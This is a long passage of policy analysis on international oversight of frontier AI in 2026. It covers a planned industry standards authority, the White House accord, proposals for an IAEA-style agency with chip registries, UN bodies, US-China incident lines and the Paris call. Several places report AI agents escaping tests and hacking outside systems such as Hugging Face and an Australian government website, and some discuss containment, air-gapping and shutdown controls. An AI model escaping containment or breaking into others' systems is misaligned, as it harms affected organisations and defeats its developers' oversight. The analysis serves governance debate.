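For a time the administration seemed likely to adopt Hassabis's idea. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for a body under the SEC. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies went ahead on their own, and on 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

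The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) describes a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to the article, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules. FINRA can bar a broker from the industry because federal law backs its decisions. Without such a law, a developer could leave the new authority.

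On 29 September President Trump instead signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee the whole process. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a clause saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

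The accord is not a law, and no foreign government signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies agreed to meet and develop standards, but that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and tests. Even if the companies published their audits, foreign regulators would struggle to compare one company's with another's, just as the safety institutes struggled to compare their own tests.

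On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is therefore due at the start of February.

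None of these steps created the forum that the executives had discussed at Évian. In September, Carney signed a call for governments to explore an international institution for frontier AI, but the United States did not sign it. In November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said that "we have to watch it".

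Trump's position is hard to reconcile with Altman's forum, which could work as promised only if the United States accepted limits on its own decisions about access. A looser forum, where American officials chaired discussions of voluntary standards, would fit his position better, much as the network of safety institutes does.

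## Proposals for a global AI agency

Sam Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for his proposed American-led forum, but the IAEA belongs to about 180 states, and no single government can shut another out of it overnight. Researchers were already proposing a similar agency for AI in 2023. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries asked the members of the United Nations to explore one.

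### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953. Its founding treaty took effect in July 1957, with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. The agency has to help countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and check that they do not use that help to make weapons. Countries without a nuclear industry accepted the checks because they wanted reactors, training and medical isotopes.

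All members of the International Atomic Energy Agency meet once a year, but its 35-seat Board of Governors makes most of the decisions. The outgoing board gives about 13 seats to countries with advanced nuclear industries, and the full membership elects the other 22. Most votes need a simple majority, and no country has a veto.

The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a member country's nuclear plants only if the country has also signed a safeguards agreement, which sets out what inspectors may check. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty exempts the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which choose the civilian sites they offer for inspection.

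Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly check countries' records of their nuclear material. Each country declares how much it has and where, and reports every change. Inspectors count fuel rods, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material could go almost directly into a weapon, they aim to detect the loss within about a month. The agency's regular budget for this work is roughly €150 million a year, about twice what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute.

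Checking a country's nuclear records cannot reveal activities it never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that accept it to give more information and admit inspectors to undeclared places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, and Brazil and Egypt had not accepted it by 2025.

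The board can cut off technical help to a country that it finds has broken its safeguards agreement, and must report the country to the UN Security Council. Only the council can impose sanctions that bind all states, and each of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier AI developers, are both permanent members.

South Africa is one of the International Atomic Energy Agency's clearest successes. The apartheid government had secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. When President F. W. de Klerk disclosed this in 1993, other governments needed to know whether any bombs or uranium remained hidden. Inspectors compared years of operating records from the enrichment plants with the uranium on hand, and made sure that the shafts for test explosions were unusable. They found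 no sign of missing material, but they had the full cooperation of a government that wanted other countries to believe it had disarmed.

North Korea did not cooperate. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. The agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council. The council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught the false declaration within months, but the agency failed because its members could not agree on how to respond.

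### What inspectors would count in AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University, describes how this kind of bookkeeping could work for frontier models. The proposal starts with the advanced chips that developers use for training, because these are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, its owners would record every sale, and auditors would check a random sample of chips to confirm that they were where the registry listed them. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control.

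Data centres would report how their chips were being used. An auditor could test these reports by sending a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not return a solution in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, which would protect the company's secrets. Inspectors could also visit to check for tampering and compare the chips on site with the reports.

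A developer would tell its regulator in advance about any training run above a certain size, such as 10^26 computing operations, and assess the run's risks. Inspectors could roughly check these declarations by counting the developer's chips. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of this size would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. A company with 500 H100s could not have completed the run in that time, but one with 50,000 could have, so it would have to show what else it used them for.

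Independent testers would examine the finished models, as the safety institutes do now when developers let them. Inspectors could also check how well a developer protects its weights from theft. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no company met the security standard for reliably keeping out organised cybercriminals.

The comparison with nuclear inspection works best for large data centres. Belfield cites a projection that a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, which would be very hard to hide. The comparison works less well for models' abilities. A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1957, but Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. The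 agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more sites, or accept that it covered only the newest models. Belfield acknowledges that his plan would be much weaker if developers could train efficiently with less computing power or spread a run across many small sites.

Models are also easy to copy. A thief can take a model's weights and leave the original in place, whereas stolen uranium is missing from its store. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that an equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). His objection is strongest for open-weight models, but it does not rule out inspecting them before release, while the weights are still in a few data centres.

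Counting chips would also have done little to prevent the incidents of 2026. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were running in a test that a chip inspector would have had no reason to question. An agency would have had to examine how OpenAI isolated its tests from the internet, which requires engineers with access to the company's systems.

The biggest difference between the IAEA and a global AI agency is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty places most of its inspections on countries without nuclear weapons and lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. An AI agency on the same terms would inspect Brazil and Kenya thoroughly but the United States and China only where they agreed, although those two countries have most of the models and the largest data centres. A global AI agency would therefore need the right to inspect the strongest states at sites those states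 had not chosen, which the IAEA has never had.

Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* suggests using aviation as the model instead, because governments restricted nuclear technology from the start, while AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency founded in the 1940s, sets safety standards and audits how well each country supervises its airlines. It cannot ground a plane, but countries can refuse flights from countries that supervise their airlines poorly.

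### Four designs for an agency

Ho and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, left the most questions undecided. Their "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would set safety standards and help countries apply them, and might later monitor compliance. Its members could be governments alone or could include companies and other groups. They list giving countries a reason to join as an unsolved problem. One suggestion, which they call speculative, is to reward members with access to advanced AI. They expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they think rival powers might share an interest in safe systems. They also worry that standards would fall behind the technology.

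*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an international agency would examine a country's laws and regulators and leave oversight of companies to that country. As a sanction, members would refuse to import goods that uncertified countries had made using AI, and they could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to them.

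Suppose a country with one frontier developer has no law requiring tests before release. The agency's assessors discover this and ask the government to pass one. The government refuses, and the country loses its certificate. If the country exports $50 billion of AI-related goods and services a year and the agency's members buy 80% of them, its exporters could lose up to $40 billion in annual sales. They would then have a strong reason to demand the law, and their government would find them harder to ignore than foreign diplomats. But if the members buy only 20%, the exporters could lose at most $10 billion a year, and the government may accept the loss.

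The sanction therefore depends on large markets taking part. Each member would be tempted to keep trading while the others gave up trade to enforce the ban, so Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to apply the import and export limits to earn its own certificate. This closes one loophole but makes joining more burdensome. Customs officers would struggle to apply the ban, because they can see a shipment of chips but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. A ban limited to AI services and chips would be easier to enforce but would threaten less trade. If the uncertified country were the United States, members would have to give up services their economies rely on and risk retaliation.

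The trade ban would be more direct than the FATF's grey list, but it too would work best on small countries that need foreign markets.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would spread the benefits of AI and check safeguards, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. It would grow out of the network of safety institutes. The institutes would first test models together, then agree on safeguards through the AI summits, and later try out inspections of data centres. The proposal relies on chips for both inspection and punishment. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", countries that the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced chips.

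This sanction needs far fewer participants than a trade ban. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict exports of advanced chips or the machines that make them, so most of the necessary controls exist. But a country could keep using chips it had already bought, and the countries that control the supply would be the hardest to punish. China already faces American restrictions and makes its own chips, so offering to restore its access would influence it more than threatening to cut it off. The United States would have to make that offer to its main rival. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and two years after he wrote, the network of institutes was still publishing advice on testing methods.

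The newest proposal, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), describes an agency with no power to impose sanctions. The agency would collect evidence about AI, support common standards for tests and incident reports, help governments train regulators, and provide a trusted place to share information about dangers. It would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, criticise Altman for leaving the UN out of his forum. But they would start without a universal treaty, with a coalition of willing states, scientists, civil society groups and companies, and they name Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the countries that could begin.

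The agency would give the network of safety institutes a permanent home and bring in countries that cannot afford an institute of their own. In the terms used for financial regulators, it would be a well-staffed network with little more power over developers than the present one. Chesterman and Hall accept that the agency will eventually need the United States and China but do not want to delay its launch until they join. Without those two governments, the agency could help a regulator in Kenya understand a test report but could not make OpenAI or DeepSeek hand over a model.

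### The calls of September and October 2026

PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) describes an earlier appeal that did not lead to a treaty. Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng and others asked for a joint safety laboratory, a compliance commission like the IAEA, and worldwide limits on the computing power used to train a model.

On 21 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make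 sure every region has access to expertise. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model's abilities pass agreed thresholds.

The statement is cautiously worded. "Explore" does not commit anyone to creating an institution, and an institution cannot stop a model just by calling a meeting. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

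The original list had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the missing countries. Almost all the signatories were therefore speaking as host countries. Regroup Playbook later put the number of supporting countries at more than 30.

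Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also preferred such a body within the UN but wanted to keep other options open, so that nobody would reject it just because it was part of the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, which relays his remarks to Politico, takes this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the organisation. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the idea, because those groups are smaller and more focused. At the same UN meetings, two other signatories made proposals: Türkiye proposed a convention on AI, and Singapore a framework convention, which usually sets out general principles and leaves the details for later.

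Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that Europe and the United States could already hold developers liable under European law and laws against hacking, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would quickly end reckless behaviour. He is right that using existing law is faster, although the AI Office had not opened a formal case by early December. But a country such as Kenya cannot rely on prosecutors in Brussels or Washington to act on its behalf, so stricter enforcement by Europe and the United States would not replace an international body.

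On 13 October, a group of scientists made a narrower proposal in an open letter. It had 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. They want developers to "air-gap" models that are capable of hacking, meaning keep them on computers with no connection to outside networks. An international body would then work out safer ways to give such models internet access. Developers would have to report every containment failure to this body, which would keep a record and eventually publish it. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, told BetaKit that the escapes during testing had prompted it (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

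This body would address the summer's incidents more directly than a registry of chips. It would also be easier to create, because it would need engineers and a reporting system but no right to enter data centres. However, an international body cannot by itself require companies to report. California and the EU already require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Their regulators could pass the reports on if the law allowed it. A new agency could start with those reports while other countries passed their own laws.

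CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens human survival. Even if he is right, a shared record of such failures would be useful, as accident reports are in aviation. Four days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, had signed the September statement. BetaKit reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate tests and releases and collect incident reports.

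Britain, France and Japan did join a later text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, that signed on 9 November. The signatories cited the September statement and promised a common framework for evaluating models, but they created no agency. They also committed to information sharing, reporting and early-warning systems for incidents, and saw value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Later that month France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government had signed and argued that market access should depend on accepting the principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Trager and colleagues had proposed a similar penalty for countries, but the Paris text contains no such penalty.

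### One agency or several

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed the general case for a central body in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single organisation has more authority than several separate ones, because states and other institutions find it harder to ignore. Taking part in it also requires fewer staff. A small country may be able to send one good official to one agency but cannot follow talks in ten places, so a fragmented system favours countries with large foreign ministries.

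Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn that a central institution may be slow to create and brittle afterwards. States negotiate for years over its powers, then find them hard to revise when the technology or politics changes. If the only institution stops working, nothing else can do its job. They conclude that the details of the design matter most, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than leaving the system fragmented.

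The IAEA's history supports part of this warning. Thirteen years passed between its statute and the treaty that made inspections compulsory for most countries, and the agency took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on the Additional Protocol. In 1992, however, its board confirmed that inspectors could ask to see undeclared places, and they used that right in North Korea a year later. An agency with a broad mandate can change some of its methods without a new treaty, but changes that require states to give up more control take much longer.

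Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI has too many uses, and governments too many conflicting interests, for one institution to handle. They expect and prefer a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. One might assess the science, another might write technical standards and a third might deal with military uses, each with the members its work requires. If talks fail in one institution, work can continue in the others. Klein and Patrick accept that these institutions may duplicate work or contradict one another, and that powerful states can use whichever one suits them.

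So far, the work of overseeing AI has been divided among several bodies instead of given to a single global agency. Biometric Update describes a division of labour at the end of 2026 in which the UN brings countries together, standards bodies write technical rules, national governments enforce them and independent evaluators check compliance. But governments have not settled who is responsible for what. After the Hugging Face attack, for instance, no international body was responsible for finding out what had gone wrong and telling every affected country.

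Chesterman and Hall reply that fragmentation harms most states, which cannot regulate frontier AI themselves and so import rules and products from countries where they have no voice. An overlapping system gives those states more meetings to attend but no more influence. On speed, Chesterman and Hall say a coalition can start before everyone agrees, and that building an institution before a disaster costs less than repairing the damage later. Belfield similarly treats an agency as the end of a gradual process that has already begun with national rules and the safety institutes.

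These replies work best for an agency with limited powers. A coalition could set up Chesterman and Hall's body fairly quickly because it would have no power to inspect or punish, and for the same reason it could fit among Klein and Patrick's overlapping institutions. The two sides disagree only about an agency with inspectors and sanctions. A coalition would not solve the problem of slowness there, because its members could agree within months and still spend years trying to persuade the United States and China to admit an inspector.

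Some jobs also suffer more than others when several bodies share them. If two organisations publish competing advice on how to test a model, regulators can choose the better one, but two chip registries would let a smuggler move chips through gaps in coverage between them. If developers report escapes to different bodies in different countries, each body may see only one odd accident where a single record would show a pattern. The scientists' containment body is easier to centralise than a chip registry, because developers would report their own failures and no government would have to let foreign inspectors count its chips.

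## Intergovernmental bodies and talks of 2026

In 2026, governments set up several modest arrangements for AI, but no agency with inspectors. The UN appointed a scientific panel and held a forum for all its members. China founded an organisation in Shanghai. The United States and China agreed to hold talks and open a communication line for incidents. Nine governments signed a declaration with AI companies in Paris. None of these arrangements can force a developer to do anything, though some of the governments involved could.

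### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, a UN General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research on the technology's risks and benefits, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do about them. Neither body deals with military AI.

The panel has 40 experts from all five UN regions, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality, so Americans and Chinese cannot dominate it. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against them, but no country has a veto in the Assembly.

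The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel argues that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. It estimates that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, agents could handle tasks about three to six times as large by May 2027, when the dialogue meets again.

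The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations in the report because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. Their caution is understandable after the United States voted against the panel, but the report gives governments no direct advice on choosing between a global agency and a looser network. The panel plans a paper on how well different governance instruments work, which may help more.

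The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. This does matter for the choice, because a chip registry that covered every country except those two would miss about nine-tenths of that computing power. The count leaves out smaller machines, and owners may keep some large ones secret, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

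The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together. Companies, researchers and campaign groups also took part. The dialogue does not make rules, and its co-chairs summarize the discussion instead of putting a text to a vote. The General Assembly wants the second session, in New York, to seek agreement on priorities for international AI governance. The dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

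The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN cannot offer such help in return for safety commitments, as the IAEA does, because private companies own the best AI models and most of the computing power.

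The United States sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission department that includes the AI Office, spoke for the EU and warned against a race to the bottom. At a private discussion that Brookings helped run later in July, several participants saw the dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract. Both views seem fair, because Kenya and Bolivia were heard at the forum but there was no decision for them to influence.

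Senior executives were more visible in another UN initiative that month, a commission launched by the International Telecommunication Union. Its members, about 44 in all, include the president of Rwanda and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, not the oversight of frontier models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

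China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where it is to be based. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that the signatories were concentrated among large emerging economies, with no Western countries and few African ones. China presents the organisation as a partner for the developing world, which makes the shortage of African members awkward.

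Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation that would help countries build their own AI capabilities and narrow what China calls the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. When China first proposed it, officials also spoke of aligning countries' rules and technical standards, which could include safety standards. But they have not described testing frontier models or inspecting the companies that build them as aims. China's economic planning agency released a separate plan for AI cooperation at the conference, with "security governance" as one of its eight areas.

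Some participants in the Brookings discussion called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They spoke anonymously and within a week of the signing, so this is weak evidence of what it will become. They also said that China had helped other countries build AI capacity mainly by releasing open models, not through diplomatic commitments. A government can download Kimi K3 without joining any organisation, so China cannot use access to such models to make members follow rules. Sam Altman's proposed forum would use access to American models in this way.

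The same participants noted that Chinese law covers misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, the three categories that international scientific reports on AI safety use. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI. The new organisation has no known power to act on a complaint, so for now foreign governments worried about a Chinese model would have to raise their concerns with the Chinese government.

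### The line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China about the risks and benefits of AI. China's statement called it an AI dialogue. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November. The two governments also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

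Such a line could still be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake this for a US military attack. A quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation, and Chinese engineers could send back data that helped the developer stop the agent. But Washington could only call if it knew about the escape, and even the developer might not know.

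An AI hotline between the United States and China would also work only if China answered it. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The hotline would be most useful during a dispute like that one, when either government might refuse to talk.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. According to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI and drug control, and an action plan for stable relations. The United States had not yet published its own account. The written result on AI was therefore a general promise from the Chinese side that did not define an incident or create a duty to report one.

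The most specific result came the next day, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The commitment Bessent described covers many more weapons and operations, but he did not explain what counts as "major" or how either side could check that the other was complying. The commitment also places no duty on companies that develop AI.

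The Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit, and China had threatened countermeasures. Bessent said American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, told Bloomberg that summits were unlikely to change the relationship substantively.

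### The Paris call

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). According to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, the list of participants included no official EU representative. The AI Office therefore had no formal part in the meeting.

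The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six countries, ten companies and four research and campaign groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The next day, the text on Government.nl added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. That text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also included "verification" among the areas that urgently needed results, but the Canadian version did not. The missing word makes little practical difference, because none of the specific commitments creates a way to check whether a company has kept its promises.

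Some of those promises address the summer's incidents. Developers agreed to have ways to shut down models during training and internal use as well as after release. This promise clearly covers tests like OpenAI's, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. It applies only to operations the developer controls, so it does not cover copies of open-weight models that other people run.

The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate", in line with their existing arrangements. Anthropic could have signed this and still withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, because the institute's access was voluntary. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In the United States, that promise adds little to the duties that states such as California already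 impose.

Governments also agreed to offer whistleblowers confidential channels and recognised that the law needs to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. A Brazilian hospital that lost its records to an escaped American AI agent might benefit from such a law, but the declaration does not say which country's courts would hear the case or who would pay.

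The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). This overstates its novelty, because sixteen companies had already made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, none of which is on the Paris list. The Seoul companies also promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The Paris text contains no shared risk limits. It is more specific than the Seoul commitments about shutting models down and sharing warnings, but it covers fewer of the major developers.

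The French presidency's statement included no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but said such promises would never work unless regulators followed them up (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). He is mostly right, although public promises can have some legal effect. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as deception, but it would have to show that the company had misled consumers. That would be difficult with such loose wording.

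The Paris call may influence later talks more than it changes companies' behaviour now. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027, which would bring the text's supporters into talks with the United States and China. But not all the signatories want common rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models.

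### Wide membership and real power

Critics of the UN's role can argue that its wide membership gives it legitimacy but no power, and that the two countries with the most control over frontier models prefer to deal with each other. The first point is largely right, since every country has a seat in the Global Dialogue but none can use it to compel a developer. The UN also has less legitimacy than its membership suggests, because a seat at a two-day meeting gives a country a voice but nobody to hold to account if a model harms it. The scientific panel has a stronger claim to expertise, which does not depend on how many governments attend.

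The second part is only partly true. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and Bessent personally worked on the incident line. Washington sent a much less senior official to Geneva. But both governments have sought wider support. The State Department runs Pax Silica, a group to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals, which had 24 signatories by late June. At its summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. China has its own organisation with 29 signatories. Each government discusses the dangers mainly with its rival, and offers other countries trade, technology and access.

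Those offers give the other countries little influence over frontier models. After the suspension of Fable 5, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to participants in the Brookings discussion. Membership in the US-led group had given them no right to that access.

Talks between the United States and China have not yet produced more control over developers than the UN has. But the UN can only ask governments to act, while either of these governments can act quickly against its own developers, as Washington did with Fable 5. If Trump and Xi agreed that developers must report every escaped agent within 24 hours, each could try to impose the rule at home, though Trump would need either a law from Congress or another creative use of existing powers.

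Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly could achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. Incident reporting would suit that role, because the two countries need to define what their new line is for, and the UN could then offer the same definition to its other 191 members.

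New York and California have coordinated how they define AI incidents. In late October, leaders who supported September's call for control of frontier models met online to discuss next steps. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which interested countries would securely share reports of serious failures and near misses, as airlines do (The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*). The countries could start without the United States and China, but they would then depend on developers to volunteer most of the reports.

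## A college of regulators for frontier AI developers

Governments have built a network for testing frontier AI and called for a global agency, but few people have argued for supervisory colleges like those for international banks. Researchers have proposed bank-style supervision of AI developers, though mostly within a single country. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. With a college, the government could probably have found out about a month earlier.

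### Proposals that borrow from bank supervision

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a law that would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they submit to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. They would begin with informal advice, but could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. Supervision would also cover systems that a developer uses only internally, which product rules often do not cover.

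Wills accepts that supervisors may defer to companies that can pay them far more, use their discretion unfairly, or attract hackers because of the secrets they hold. The proposal has a government supervise developers under its own law and gives foreign regulators no role.

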